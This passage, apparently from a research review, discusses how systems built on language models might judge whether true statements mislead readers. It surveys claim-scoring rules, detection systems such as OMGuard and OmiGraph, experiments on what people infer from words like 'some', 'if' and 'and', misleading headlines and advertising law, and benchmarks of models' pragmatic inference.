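Another remedy is to weight each inference by its reader inference rate. The score is the sum of the rates of the inferences that follow, divided by the sum of all the rates. For the five inferences in the table, this is 2.8 ÷ 4.0, or 0.70. Weighting keeps far-fetched inferences from lowering a claim's score much. If the model added "John has a bad temper", which 5% of readers infer, the unweighted score would fall from 0.6 to 0.5, but the weighted score would fall only from 0.70 to 0.69.

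It does not prevent padding, though. Nearly every reader would accept that John had a fight with someone, so the five restatements would each have a rate of about 100% and raise the weighted score to 0.87. Restatements would get little weight if researchers asked readers what they had learned from the sentence, rather than whether each restatement is true, because few readers would mention them.

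A more robust rule would ignore the supported inferences and report the highest rate among the unsupported ones. This is 80% for the John and Marilyn sentence, however many restatements the model lists. It means that at least 80% of readers will form a belief that the evidence does not support, and a user could compare that figure with a threshold. The rule would still fail if the model left the order of events off its list, and the system would need a way to estimate the rates.

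The model's confidence is not a substitute for these rates. A model could be certain that 40% of readers will infer the cause, or have no idea whether the figure is 10% or 70%. Discounting uncertain inferences also raises a claim's score when the model is unsure whether readers will draw an inference that the evidence does not support. The claim then looks safer because the model is less sure how people will read it.

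### An innocent claim that loses points

Claim expansion also lowers a claim's score for inferences that people reasonably accept but that do not follow logically, as in the Fed example from Chan and colleagues.

Suppose the knowledge base says that the Fed may raise interest rates by 0.5%. Someone submits that sentence as a claim, and the model lists four inferences:

- The Fed may raise rates by 0.5%.
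- The Fed may raise rates.
- The Fed may not raise rates by 0.5%.
- The Fed has not made its decision yet.

Only the first two follow logically, so the claim scores 0.5. The misleading sentence about John and Marilyn scores higher, at 0.6, even though the Fed claim is an exact copy of a verified statement. A low score does not automatically lead to rejection, but any threshold that flagged the John and Marilyn sentence would also flag the Fed claim.

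A developer could fix part of this by having the solver accept "possibly *p*" whenever the knowledge base does not rule out *p*. The Fed inference would then pass. The solver would still catch someone who wrote that French tariffs "may" rise when, according to the knowledge base, they will, because the knowledge base then rules out the possibility that they won't. However, it would also accept that other European countries' tariffs may rise, which is the inference that Chan and colleagues most want to catch. The change also wouldn't help with inferences that aren't about possibility. If the knowledge base contains the sentence "some banks failed a test", a reader of that exact sentence will infer that not all of them did, but the solver cannot derive this.

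A broader fix is to replace the solver with a model that reads the evidence as a person would. A prompt from *VeriTrail* (2025), a method for detecting when a model's output goes beyond its sources, would suit this task. It has the model judge whether a careful reader of the sources would naturally infer the whole claim without making any assumptions. For example, evidence that John worked on several team projects does not justify saying that he "highlights the importance of collaboration". *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) similarly provides labels that separate inferences a passage implies from those it states, contradicts or leaves open.

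The inference that the Fed may not raise rates would probably pass the *VeriTrail* test. But the developer would lose the solver's guarantee, and the evidence could mislead the model. If the knowledge base contained the sentence about John and Marilyn word for word but not the dates, a careful reader would infer the wrong order from it, and the check would approve the same inference from the claim.

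### Comparing two interpretations

Another design has the model interpret both the message and the evidence, then compare the two interpretations. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, applied it to news previews, the headlines and images people see on social media before opening an article. The model writes one interpretation from the preview alone and another from the full article, then compares them and returns a verdict with an explanation. A preview counts as misleading only if the difference substantially changes what the event seems to be or imply.

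This handles the Fed example well. A reader of the claim and a reader of the knowledge base would both think the Fed might not raise rates, so there is no difference to report. In the John and Marilyn example, the two readers would disagree about the order of events if the full context included the dates.

Li, Wu and colleagues trained a small model to work this way and called the system OMGuard. They tested it on 1,000 previews from MM-Misleading, a benchmark labeled by two larger models that had to agree. OMGuard was right 86% of the time. The same small model was right 84% of the time when they trained it to give only the label, which is close to a direct verdict. OMGuard caught more of the misleading previews than the label-only model did (88% versus 75%), but it also wrongly flagged more of the harmless ones (16% versus 7%).

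Whether OMGuard or the label-only model is better depends on how common misleading previews are. In the benchmark, half of the previews are misleading. If only 200 out of 10,000 were misleading, OMGuard would catch 176 of them and wrongly flag 1,568 harmless ones, for a precision of about 10%. The label-only model would catch 150 and wrongly flag 686, for a precision of about 18%.

Reasoning models also often raised false alarms. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model caught 42% of misleading previews and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones. Its reasoning version caught 71% but wrongly flagged 32%, because it often treated minor, harmless differences as misleading. Any design that looks for differences needs a good way to tell which ones matter.

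Poor interpretations can also make the verdict wrong. When the researchers gave the small model GPT-4.1's interpretations in place of its own, its accuracy rose by 13 percentage points without the OMGuard training and by 4 points with it. Larger models barely improved, which suggests that they already interpreted the texts well and that their mistakes came from the comparison.

A good explanation of why a headline is misleading helps models rewrite it. They succeeded about 86% of the time on average when given one, and 17% of the time when given only the label "misleading". But the method treats the full article as the truth, so it cannot detect an article that misleads from beginning to end.

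### Reconstructing omitted facts

Many messages have no fuller version to compare them with. Two systems instead search other reports from the same period for what a message leaves out.

OmiGraph, the system Wang and colleagues built, takes a news post and a collection of articles from the preceding days. It finds the articles most similar to the post and splits everything into sentences. A language model then compares the post with the articles, identifies information the post omits, and suggests a motive for each omission, such as "to downplay the political motivations behind actions". The system turns the sentences into graph nodes and the motives into links between them. A neural network combines this graph with the output of an ordinary misinformation detector and returns the probability that the post is fake.

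Wang and colleagues tested OmiGraph on 6,483 English posts and 39,066 Chinese ones. Adding it to a detector based on BERT, an older language model, raised macro-F1 from 0.71 to 0.75 in English and from 0.79 to 0.84 in Chinese. Adding it to GPT-4o-mini's direct verdicts raised the English score from 0.56 to 0.73. Much of that larger gain probably comes from training on labelled posts, since the trained BERT detector reached 0.71 without information about omissions.

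The researchers also tested OmiGraph without the news articles, asking the language model to make up plausible omissions instead. The English score was 0.73 or 0.74, depending on the prompt, so the system kept more than half of its gain over BERT. This suggests that much of the benefit does not depend on finding what a post really left out.

The language model in *Latent Causal Void* (Li, Jian and colleagues, 2026) only has to identify what is missing, whereas OmiGraph's has to guess why the writer left something out. The system retrieves three articles from the previous week and pairs each one with each sentence of the post. For every pair, the model writes a short phrase describing a fact that is in the article but missing from the sentence, or reports that nothing is missing. A graph network then uses the phrases to classify the post as real or fake.

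Latent Causal Void reached a macro-F1 of 0.79 in English and 0.89 in Chinese, 2.6 and 2.8 percentage points above OmiGraph's best published results. The comparison is hard to trust. Li, Jian and colleagues did not release their code, and although they write that they re-ran every other baseline, almost all of those figures match the ones in the OmiGraph paper to four decimal places, including the standard deviations. Even the scores for the direct verdict are identical, although one paper used GPT-4o-mini and the other lists a Llama model. Their tests of reduced versions of the system are more informative. Replacing the descriptions of missing facts with plain links lowered the score by about 3 points, and removing the retrieved articles lowered it by about 4.

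Neither system has been shown to detect true statements that mislead. The labels in both tests are "real" and "fake", so a system could score well by recognising false posts. Omission is also a weak sign that a report is misleading, because every report leaves something out. When Wang and colleagues had a model classify the omissions in a sample of posts, real news simplified complex issues more often than misinformation did.

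OmiGraph's prompt makes this worse by stating that omissions are intentional. In one example, a Chinese power company's post about a routine inspection of its lines was real, but the model suggested that the company had left out news of power shortages elsewhere to avoid worrying people about its service. Latent Causal Void avoids guessing at motives, but it does not check whether a missing fact would change what readers believe.

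### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Evidence it needs | How it models readers | Where the threshold comes from | Main weakness | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | Optional, but weak without it | Not stated | Hidden in the model's answer | May judge truth instead of misleadingness | Yes, often on real or fake labels |
| Claim expansion | A knowledge base | A list of inferences | Not specified | Score depends on the list and penalises reasonable inferences | No, only proposed |
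| Comparing interpretations | A fuller version of the message | An interpretation of the message alone | The model's sense of a substantial difference | Treats the fuller version as the truth | Yes, on news previews |
| Reconstructing omissions | Related reports | None | Learned from real and fake labels | Many omissions are harmless | Yes, but not on true statements that mislead |

Comparing interpretations has the best support so far, because it was tested on previews that were misleading without being false. It also avoids the problem with the Fed example. But it did only slightly better than a direct verdict, and that advantage may shrink as models improve. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites research in which splitting claims into simpler parts helped weak verifiers more than strong ones. An explicit interpretation would still be useful, because an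 editor can read it and disagree with it.

A system could also combine these designs. It could retrieve related reports, as Latent Causal Void does, and use them as the fuller context when comparing interpretations. It could then list the inferences on which the two interpretations differ and estimate the share of readers who would draw each one. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, but researchers could check its estimates directly by showing the same statements to readers and counting how many draw each inference.

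## Experiments on what people infer from true statements

People draw some inferences far more often than others, even when the same reasoning supports both. On Grice's account, readers assume that a writer who says "some" or "good" would have said "all" or "excellent" if they could have. Yet in one set of experiments, almost 90% of people inferred "not all" from "some", while fewer than 40% inferred "not excellent" from "good". A judge that applied only Grice's account could not predict this difference.

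### "Some" and other weak words

In *Scalar diversity*, van Tiel, van Miltenburg and colleagues (2016) tested 43 pairs of weaker and stronger words. Participants read a short statement, such as Mary saying that a movie is good, and answered yes or no to whether they would conclude that Mary thinks it is not excellent. According to Linglib's summary of the study, also titled *Scalar Diversity*, the rates ranged from 4% of participants inferring "not happy" from "content" to 100% inferring "not free" from "cheap". An airline that called a free upgrade "cheap" would therefore mislead almost everyone, while a manager who called a happy team "content" would mislead very few people. Aparicio and Ronai (2025) note that this range was unexpected because researchers had assumed that findings about one pair of words would apply to all of them.

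Van Tiel's team ran the test twice, with 25 and 29 people, so the rate for any single pair is imprecise. For example, a rate of 40% among 29 people has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The overall pattern is more reliable, since the two experiments' results were closely correlated (r = 0.91).

Asking people whether they would draw an inference may also prompt them to draw it. Someone who reads that a movie is good may not think about "excellent" until the experimenter mentions it. *Scalar inference calculation through the lens of degree estimates* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers tested the sentence "Some of the B's are in the box on the left" in two ways. When they asked whether people would infer that not all the B's were in the box, 62% said yes. When they showed a picture with all the B's in the box and asked whether the sentence described it correctly,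 only 34% said no. The first figure may be too high because the question mentions "all", and the second may be too low because people can notice that a description is odd and still accept it.

Small changes in the wording of a question also affect the answers. In another experiment from the same account, some participants had to say whether a speaker thinks that not all of the questions are easy, and others whether the speaker could think that all of them are. The first wording led to more readings of "some" as "not all", and likewise of "possible" as "not certain". Any figure for how many readers take "the tariffs may rise" as a sign of doubt will therefore depend on how the researcher asks.

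A yes-or-no question can also miss inferences. People often take "not excellent" to mean something worse than it literally says, such as "mediocre". A participant who thinks that Mary's movie was good but short of excellent might therefore answer "no", because "not excellent" sounds too harsh. *Scalar inference calculation through the lens of degree estimates* tested this by asking 91 people for ratings from 0 to 100. One group read that the movie was good, another that it was excellent, and a third that it was not excellent. The third group gave lower ratings than the other two. This method avoids suggesting the stronger word to people who read the weaker one, but it doesn't directly give a reader inference rate, since a rating of 70 doesn't show whether someone has ruled out "excellent".

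Context also changes how often people draw these inferences. Ronai and Xiang (2021), in *Quantifying scalar diversity*, put the weaker word in a reply to a question that contained the stronger one. People are more likely to infer that a movie is not excellent if Mary calls it good after being asked whether it is excellent. The same sentence can therefore lead people to draw the inference at different rates in an interview and in a headline.

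How strongly "some" implies "not all" varies more in everyday speech than laboratory experiments suggest. In one experiment, 243 people rated 1,363 uses of "some" from recorded American telephone calls, judging how close each sentence was in meaning to a version with "some, but not all", from 1 (very different) to 7 (the same). The average was 3.9, and fewer than half of the ratings were above the midpoint. "I sold some of them" scored 6.8, while "That would take some planning" scored 1.4, presumably because nobody would think of "all planning" as an alternative. These ratings don't measure how often readers draw the inference either, but they show that a judge can't apply a single rate to every use of "some".

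### "If", "or" and "and"

Psychologists usually study "if" by asking which conclusions people accept. For example, the rule "If he has measles, then he has a fever" logically implies that he has a fever if he has measles, and that he does not have measles if he has no fever. It does not logically imply that he has measles if he has a fever, or that he has no fever if he does not have measles. Someone who reads "if" as "if and only if" should accept all four conclusions.

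Across 39 experiments with 2,378 participants, 42% accepted all four inferences. The figure was 39% when people judged a conclusion the experimenter gave them, 43% when they chose from a list, and 50% when they wrote their own. So the "if and only if" pattern does not depend on the experimenter suggesting the conclusion. But the percentage is only an indirect measure of how people read "if". A participant might conclude that a feverish patient has measles because the diagnosis seems likely, without thinking that measles is the only cause of fever.

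Whether readers take "if" to mean "only if" may depend on what they want to know. In an example from Cariani and Rips's *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection*, a teacher says that a student will pass the class if she turns in the final paper. This sounds more like "only if" as an answer to "What does she have to do to pass?" than as an answer to "What happens if she turns in the paper?"

The evidence for this effect is mixed. *Focus Influences the Presence of Conditional Perfection* (Farr, 2011) found the "only if" reading significantly more often when the condition was the focus of the sentence, and infrequently otherwise. Cariani and Rips found little or no effect of the question.

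Evcen, Bale and Barner also varied what the speaker knew. The speaker has tested either all three buttons or only two, and says that pressing the blue button will play a dog barking. Participants decide whether the orange button will play a dog sound too. If the speaker tested all three and was asked which ones play a dog sound, leaving out the orange button is good evidence that it doesn't, but the omission isn't evidence if the speaker never tried that button.

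The tariff sentence from Chan and colleagues, "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%", could therefore mislead an importer looking for anything that might stop the increase. It could have much less effect on an economist who only wants to know what happens if rates stay where they are. A judge given only this sentence has no information about which of them will read it.

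*Modality, Probability, and Mental Models* (Hinterecker, Knauff and Johnson-Laird, 2016) also provides direct evidence on "or". Participants read sentences of the form "A or B or both" and judged whether it followed that A and B might both happen. In one example, A was space tourism becoming widely popular within 50 years, and B was the development of antigravity materials. Most participants accepted the inference. If both may happen, then B may happen, so the result supports Chan and colleagues' prediction about "France or some other European countries".

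The experiment does not show how many readers would get the idea from the sentence, because some participants may already have thought both events possible. A better test would ask two groups about tariffs on other European countries, one after reading the "or" sentence and the other after reading only that France's tariffs will rise. The difference between the groups' answers would measure what "or" adds.

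The closest evidence on "and" comes from *Are false implicatures lies?* (2018), for which Weissman and Terkourafi needed 15 dialogues that reliably produced implicatures. They asked groups of 10 to 14 people how likely each implied fact was in draft dialogues, then rewrote the weak ones until more than 70% of the ratings for every dialogue were on the expected side. One dialogue relied on readers taking "and" to mean "and then". This supports the reading of the John and Marilyn sentence that Chan and colleagues assume, but the researchers chose and revised their dialogues to produce the implicatures, so 70% is not an estimate of how often people read an ordinary "and" that way.

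### When people call a misleading statement a lie

Weissman and Terkourafi then used the dialogues to test whether people consider false implicatures lies. In one, Sarah has had a meltdown in an art studio, and Alex reports that she "picked up a hammer and broke a statue". Each participant read one of three versions of the background. In the first, Sarah smashed the statue with the hammer, so Alex's words and their implication were both true. In the second, she picked up the hammer but kicked the statue over, so only the implication was false. In the third, Alex broke the statue by accident and blamed Sarah.

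Sixty Americans rated whether the speaker had lied, from 1 (definitely not a lie) to 7 (definitely a lie). Twenty of them saw each version of each dialogue. The researchers left out one ironic dialogue that did not work as intended. On average, people gave the fully true versions 1.4, the outright lies 6.2 and the false implicatures 3.0. They treated only three of the 14 false implicatures much like lies. These three involved a number, a repeated verb and a repeated noun, and the researchers question whether they are implicatures.

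The "and then" dialogue was among the eight that people rated about the same as the truth. Most people who read a sentence like the one about John and Marilyn may therefore believe the wrong order of events and still say, after learning the real order, that the writer didn't lie. With 20 ratings per version, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. But the gap between what people infer and what they call a lie is large enough that a model that learned from people's answers to "Did the speaker lie?" would pass many statements that mislead them.

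### Headlines that misdirect

Laboratory experiments with sentences show which inferences people draw, but not whether a misleading text still affects people who also read the facts. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues studied this in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), using accurate headlines that emphasised a minor point. In the first experiment, as described in Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 51 Australian students read invented news stories. One reported that burglaries had risen slightly in the short term (by 0.2% over the last year, according to Konnikova in the *New Yorker*) but had fallen much more over the long term. Half the students saw the headline "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate" and the other half saw "Number of Burglaries Going Up".

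Students who saw the misleading headline scored 46% on a quiz about what they had read, while the others scored 58%. Both groups read the same article, so the headline affected what they remembered even though the correct information followed it.

Misleading headlines worsened students' memory of the factual stories, but the students still drew sound inferences, according to the *New Yorker* article quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014). The misdirection was obvious enough for them to notice and correct. Ecker and colleagues also report effects on people's reasoning and intentions. These probably came from the experiment's opinion pieces, where headlines had no effect on memory, according to Pacific Standard. Readers can easily check a headline about burglaries against the figures below it, but an opinion piece may not contain anything as definite to check.

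The second experiment used 47 more students and fake crime reports, each with a photograph of someone involved, such as the victim, the culprit or the prosecutor. Sometimes the headline and first paragraph were about someone other than the person in the photograph. When the headline and first paragraph focused on the culprit, students felt less positive about photographs of victims and prosecutors. The reports contained nothing negative about these people. A judge that listed the claims readers would infer could miss this effect completely, because a less favourable impression of a face isn't a claim anyone can check.

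Later corrections do not fully undo false implications. Rich and Zaragoza (2016), in *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports*, compared mistaken causes that a news report stated with ones that it only implied. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* reports that the implied ones were harder to correct, and that the first experiment had 357 participants. Readers who have inferred a cause themselves seem to keep believing it. This is a reason to check for false implications before publication.

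### What readers learn from the headline alone

Many people never open the article. Rony (2025), in *When News Headlines Go Wrong*, a dissertation at the University of Maryland, tested what they learn from headlines by themselves. The experiment had 399 American participants, recruited online. Each saw three headlines, either in a misleading version or in one that Rony had corrected in one of three ways:

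- **Adding context.** "Sleeping with the light on may be harmful to you" became "Sleeping with moderate light on may be harmful to you".
- **Removing emotional wording.** The phrase "Bloody secret revealed" disappeared from a headline about the use of unborn cows' blood in lab-grown meat.
- **Adding uncertainty.** A headline about scientists who believed they had detected a radio signal from an alien planet gained the words "pending confirmation".

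Participants then answered one scored multiple-choice question about each headline. The table converts their average scores out of three into percentages.

| Type of correction | Correct answers, misleading headline | Correct answers, corrected headline |
|---|---|---|
| Adding context | 29% | 66% |
| Removing emotional wording | 27% | 61% |
| Adding uncertainty | 26% | 68% |

A few words changed the share of correct answers by 34 to 42 points, but the design made a large effect more likely. Rony chose questions that would separate the two groups, and a corrected headline could contain the answer. Someone who has just read "pending confirmation" can easily answer a question about whether scientists have confirmed the signal. Rony also tried the headlines on 20 people first and reworded three pairs that had not produced a large enough gap or enough correct answers. The experiment therefore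 shows that short corrections can prevent misunderstandings, but not how much the average misleading headline misleads.

About a third of the answers were still wrong after the corrections. Testing only the misleading headlines could have led Rony to blame them for every wrong answer, including those people would have given anyway.

Participants also rated the emotional headlines as much less credible than the corrected versions. For headlines that lacked context or left out uncertainty, the difference in credibility was not statistically significant, even though these headlines led most participants to the wrong answer. Asking readers whether a headline seems misleading would therefore miss many of the headlines that mislead them, so researchers have to ask readers what they believe instead.

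### Vaccine stories that fact-checkers did not flag

*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024, *Science*) estimated the large-scale effect of such content. It combined Facebook's records of what its users saw with two experiments on a total of 18,725 participants.

VaccineNation's *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation* describes both experiments. In the first, 8,603 Americans rated their willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine before and after seeing either a neutral post or one of 40 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. A single false claim lowered their intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points on average. The effect varied a lot between claims, and some false claims had little effect.

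The second experiment used 90 widely shared articles about vaccines and 10,122 people. A separate group rated each headline on several qualities, such as how surprising or plausible it was and whether it suggested that the vaccine was harmful. Only the suggestion of harm consistently predicted a headline's effect on people's intentions to get vaccinated. False headlines lowered those intentions more than true ones, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for how harmful each headline made the vaccine seem.

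The researchers then used human ratings and a language-processing model to predict the effect of 13,206 links shared on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. They multiplied each predicted effect by the number of users who had seen the link. Fact-checkers had flagged some of the links as false, out of context or a mixture, but these received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the research, flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while unflagged stories that suggested the vaccine was harmful lowered them by an estimated 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

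The most viewed story was a *Chicago Tribune* article whose headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID vaccination and that the CDC was investigating why. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). The article said that the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline suggested that the vaccine was responsible. Like "and" in the John and Marilyn sentence, "two weeks after" can make people infer a cause.

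This is some of the best evidence that a check on truth alone misses content that matters. But the experiments measured whether people intended to get vaccinated, not whether they had formed an unsupported belief. One reader of the *Tribune* headline might conclude that the vaccine killed the doctor, which the evidence did not support. Another might conclude only that health officials were taking a death seriously enough to investigate, which was true, and decide to wait. Both reactions would lower the average intention to get vaccinated, and so could an accurate, carefully worded report of a real side effect. The 46-fold figure therefore applies to vaccine-sceptical content, which is not the same category as misleading content.

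The same distinction affects the estimate that up to 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated if nobody on Facebook had seen these stories. The estimate assumes that all of the stories were removed, including any that were true and gave readers the right impression. A judge that flagged only unsupported inferences would have prevented only part of the effect, and the study cannot show how much. The estimate also leaves out videos, photographs and posts without links, and relies on predictions for nearly all the links.

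### How advertising law counts misled consumers

Regulators and courts have been deciding for decades whether true statements in advertisements mislead people. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) judges an advertisement by its *net impression*, meaning what consumers take from it as a whole. An ad can be deceptive even if every sentence in it is true, and it needs to mislead only a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

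Kraft advertised that it made each of its cheese slices from five ounces of milk. This was true, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. The FTC found that the ads implied that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in *Kraft, Inc. v. FTC* (1992). The court also held that the FTC could identify a reasonably clear implied claim by reading the ads, without a survey. In effect, the commissioners gave the kind of direct verdict that some researchers now ask language models for.

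A company that sues a competitor over a literally true ad usually needs evidence of how consumers understood it, and often commissions a survey. Suppose researchers show one group of shoppers an ad with the line "made from five ounces of milk" and show a control group the same ad without that line. They ask both groups whether a slice contains as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and 40% of the test group and 12% of the control group say yes. The net rate is 40 − 12 = 28 percentage points.

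The 12% may have already believed this about cheese, guessed, or agreed because the question suggested it. The test group presumably includes similar people, so subtracting the control figure removes their answers. This is the best available correction for questions that themselves prompt the inference, because both groups answer the same question. Most of the laboratory studies of "some" and "good" have no such control, so their rates include people who would have said yes whatever they read.

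The result depends on the control ad and the size of the groups. If the control ad still showed a glass of milk being poured over the cheese, it might create the same false belief, and subtracting its result would understate the deception. If it dropped an unrelated health claim along with the milk line, the effect measured for the milk line would include the effect of the health claim. The margin of error on the 28 points is about 8 points either way with 200 people in each group, and about 16 with 50, in which case the true figure could be as low as 12.

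Courts have no fixed threshold for the share of people an ad must mislead to be deceptive. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. FTC* (1973), an appeals court wrote that it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an ad misled 15%, or even 10%, of the buying public. In *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), another appeals court accepted a survey in which the name and advertising of a heartburn remedy, Mylanta Night Time Strength, led 15% of respondents to believe wrongly that it was specially designed for heartburn at night. The 28 points in the example would be well above these figures.

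These precedents give a judge a defensible number, which theories of implicature do not. But that number suits advertising law, where the seller profits from the buyer's mistake and can usually fix the wording at little cost. A newspaper reporting an unexplained death after a vaccination has a harder choice, because leaving out the vaccination could mislead readers in the other direction.

### Differences between readers

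A single rate can combine groups that interpret the same words very differently. Most adults consider "Some giraffes have long necks" an odd thing to say, since all giraffes have them, but in an early experiment children aged 8 to 10 accepted sentences like this 89% of the time. Language may also matter. In the 39 experiments on conditionals, 42% of people gave answers that fit reading "if" as "if and only if", but participants in two experiments with German speakers did not read *wenn*, the German word for "if", that way. The tasks differed, so language may not be the whole explanation.

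Culture affects whether people think a speaker has done anything wrong. Weissman and Terkourafi cite research in which English speakers considered some statements deceptive, while Spanish speakers in eastern Ecuador considered them merely polite. In another study, Mopan Maya participants counted an accidental false claim as a lie, but Americans did not.

The effect of readers' knowledge is harder to study, because people who know the facts may recognise an implication without believing it. A doctor who reads a headline saying that a man died two weeks after a vaccination can see what it suggests, but also knows that some people will die in any two-week period. The doctor and a worried patient may give the same answer when researchers ask what the headline implies, but different answers when asked what caused the death. Only the second question shows whether the headline misled them.

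There is little evidence on how readers' politics affect what they infer. In the first experiment by Allen and colleagues, the effect of false claims on vaccination intentions did not differ significantly by party, age or gender. Rony found no significant link between people's political views and how well they understood the headlines, or between understanding and their self-reported habits of checking news. But 79% of Rony's participants were men, most leaned conservative, and the headlines were mainly about lifestyle, health and science, chosen to avoid strong political reactions. Neither result shows how Democrats and Republicans would read Yi's example of accurate poverty figures under Trump and Biden, since many readers would already have an opinion about whom to blame.

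## Tests of whether models draw the inferences people draw

Because language models share some of people's reasoning habits, Chan and colleagues want to use them to check for misleading claims, treating the shared habits "as a feature rather than a bug". This works only if the habits match closely. A model will miss misleading statements if it draws fewer inferences than readers do, and will flag harmless ones if it draws more. Researchers have found models making both mistakes.

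### Reading too much into a question

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tested whether 12 models could work out what a speaker means by a question. Each item has a question, a context and five possible meanings. In one item, a timid house guest asks a host sitting beside an open, drafty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The right answer is "Please close the window." The other options would suit the same question in other contexts, so a model can't find the answer from the question alone.

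On 400 hard items, people gave the expected answer 88% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65%. GPT-5 scored 62%, the same as the older GPT-4o, and the small GPT-5-Nano scored 45%.

The gap between people and models is partly due to how Arai and Ren chose the items. They kept only those on which at least four out of five annotators agreed, so if the human score comes from the same annotators, it could not have been below 80%. They then selected the hard items partly because models and annotators disagreed about them. GPT-4o scored 82% on the full set, but it had written the contexts and answer options, which may have helped it.

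When a model is used as a judge, the kinds of errors it makes matter more than its scores. In one item, a confident older sibling asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a kind offer, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music asks, looking sheepish, for the volume to be turned down. People took this as a simple request, but a model interpreted it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music. Arai and Ren conclude that models often pick interpretations that are possible but stronger than the context supports, and that people are slower to assume bad intentions.

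A judge with this tendency would overestimate how many readers draw a harsh inference, and so would wrongly flag some statements as misleading. Better instructions helped the small models but barely changed the larger models' scores. GPT-5-Nano's score on the full set rose from 41% to as much as 73% when the researchers told it to consider the question, the context and the speaker's intention in turn.

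DRInQ also leaves out the cases in which a judge would need the most skill. The researchers dropped about a fifth of the original items because they failed the four-out-of-five rule. But people often disagree about what a sentence implies, and a judge would have to predict how many readers will draw a given inference. A model could score 100% on DRInQ without being able to tell whether that share is 40% or 70%.

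Earlier researchers more often reported the opposite problem, that models took indirect remarks too literally. This problem seems to depend partly on model size. *Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) compared six models with 54 people on 30 indirect remarks, some of them veiled requests for help. The larger models came closer to people's interpretations, while the smaller ones struggled.

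### Which implicatures models find hard

Models handle some kinds of implicature much better than others. *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs* (Kang, 2026), a paper from a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, tested 20 people and two small models on the same 36 items. Each item had a short context, a sentence and two interpretations to choose from. People averaged 92.1%, or about 91% without the three attention checks that this figure seems to include. GPT-4o-mini scored 86.1% and Gemini-flash-1.5 80.6%. The differences were not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real one.

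Both models were right every time about "some" and about numbers, as in "I'm taking five courses", which implies exactly five. They did worst on roundabout descriptions of ability, such as "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board", where the intended answer was that she did not paint it. Kang acknowledges that a reader might conclude only that she may or may not have painted it, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable.

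People did worst on roundabout descriptions of causes, such as "The intruders were the reason behind the passing of the victims," giving the intended answer only 79% of the time. A model that always gave the intended answer would score higher than people but would be a worse guide to what they infer. Any test with one correct answer per item has this problem, because it measures whether a model finds the intended meaning, and a judge has to know how many readers will find it.

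The two models are also old and small. Their perfect scores on "some" suggest that the standard example of implicature is no longer very hard for models, at least when they only have to choose between two interpretations.

### Judging a text and writing one

In claim expansion, a model lists the inferences readers will draw, so it has to produce sentences as well as judge them. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) tested 14 models on up to three tasks, comparing them as "listeners", which judge someone else's words, and as "speakers", which choose their own.

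The first task used German political questions that contain a false assumption, just as "How old is the current king of France?" assumes that France has a king. As a speaker, a model had to reject the assumption in its answer. As a listener, it had to classify another answer as accepting or rejecting the assumption. On one set of questions, GPT-4o rejected only 38% of the false assumptions as a speaker, but agreed with human annotators on 63% of the answers as a listener. On the other set, it scored slightly higher as a speaker (84%) than as a listener (78%). The comparison favours listeners because the researchers gave them the false assumption, while speakers had to detect it.

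The second task was about assumptions implied by small words. For example, "a sun" wrongly suggests that there are several suns, so "the sun" is better. Ten of the 14 models were better at judging finished sentences than at choosing the missing word. Qwen-3-14B, for example, judged 98% of the sentences correctly but chose the right word only 42% of the time. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the strongest models, always chose the right word but judged only 86% and 82% of the sentences correctly.

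In the third task, on deduction, GPT-5 was perfect in both roles. Several other models often did not follow the required answer format, which would cause problems in an automated fact-checker.

Sieker and Zarrieß's item-by-item results for the second task show that models were usually no more likely to choose the right word for a sentence when they judged it correctly. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model with good verdicts will also write good lists of inferences, and would have to test the lists separately. The general finding that many models judge better than they produce seems to favour direct verdicts over claim expansion, but it is less useful here because Sieker and Zarrieß did not test implicature, and filling in a missing word is very different from listing what readers will infer.

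### Applying logical rules too rigidly

Models can also draw the wrong inference by following a logical rule that people would set aside. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2025), who proposed claim expansion a year later, studied this in *RULEBREAKERS*, for which they created 25,600 short arguments in matched pairs. The premises of one argument are that Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and that Anne is not in Sweden. By the rule "P or Q; not Q; therefore P", Anne is in Stockholm. People who know that Stockholm is in Sweden reject this conclusion because it contradicts the second premise.

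The other half of the pair replaces Sweden with Germany. Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Germany, and she is not in Germany, so she is in Stockholm. The logical form is the same, but the conclusion is now sensible. Chan and colleagues call the Swedish version a *rulebreaker*. Other pairs use a rule about "if", or replace cities and countries with things like trumpets and brass instruments.

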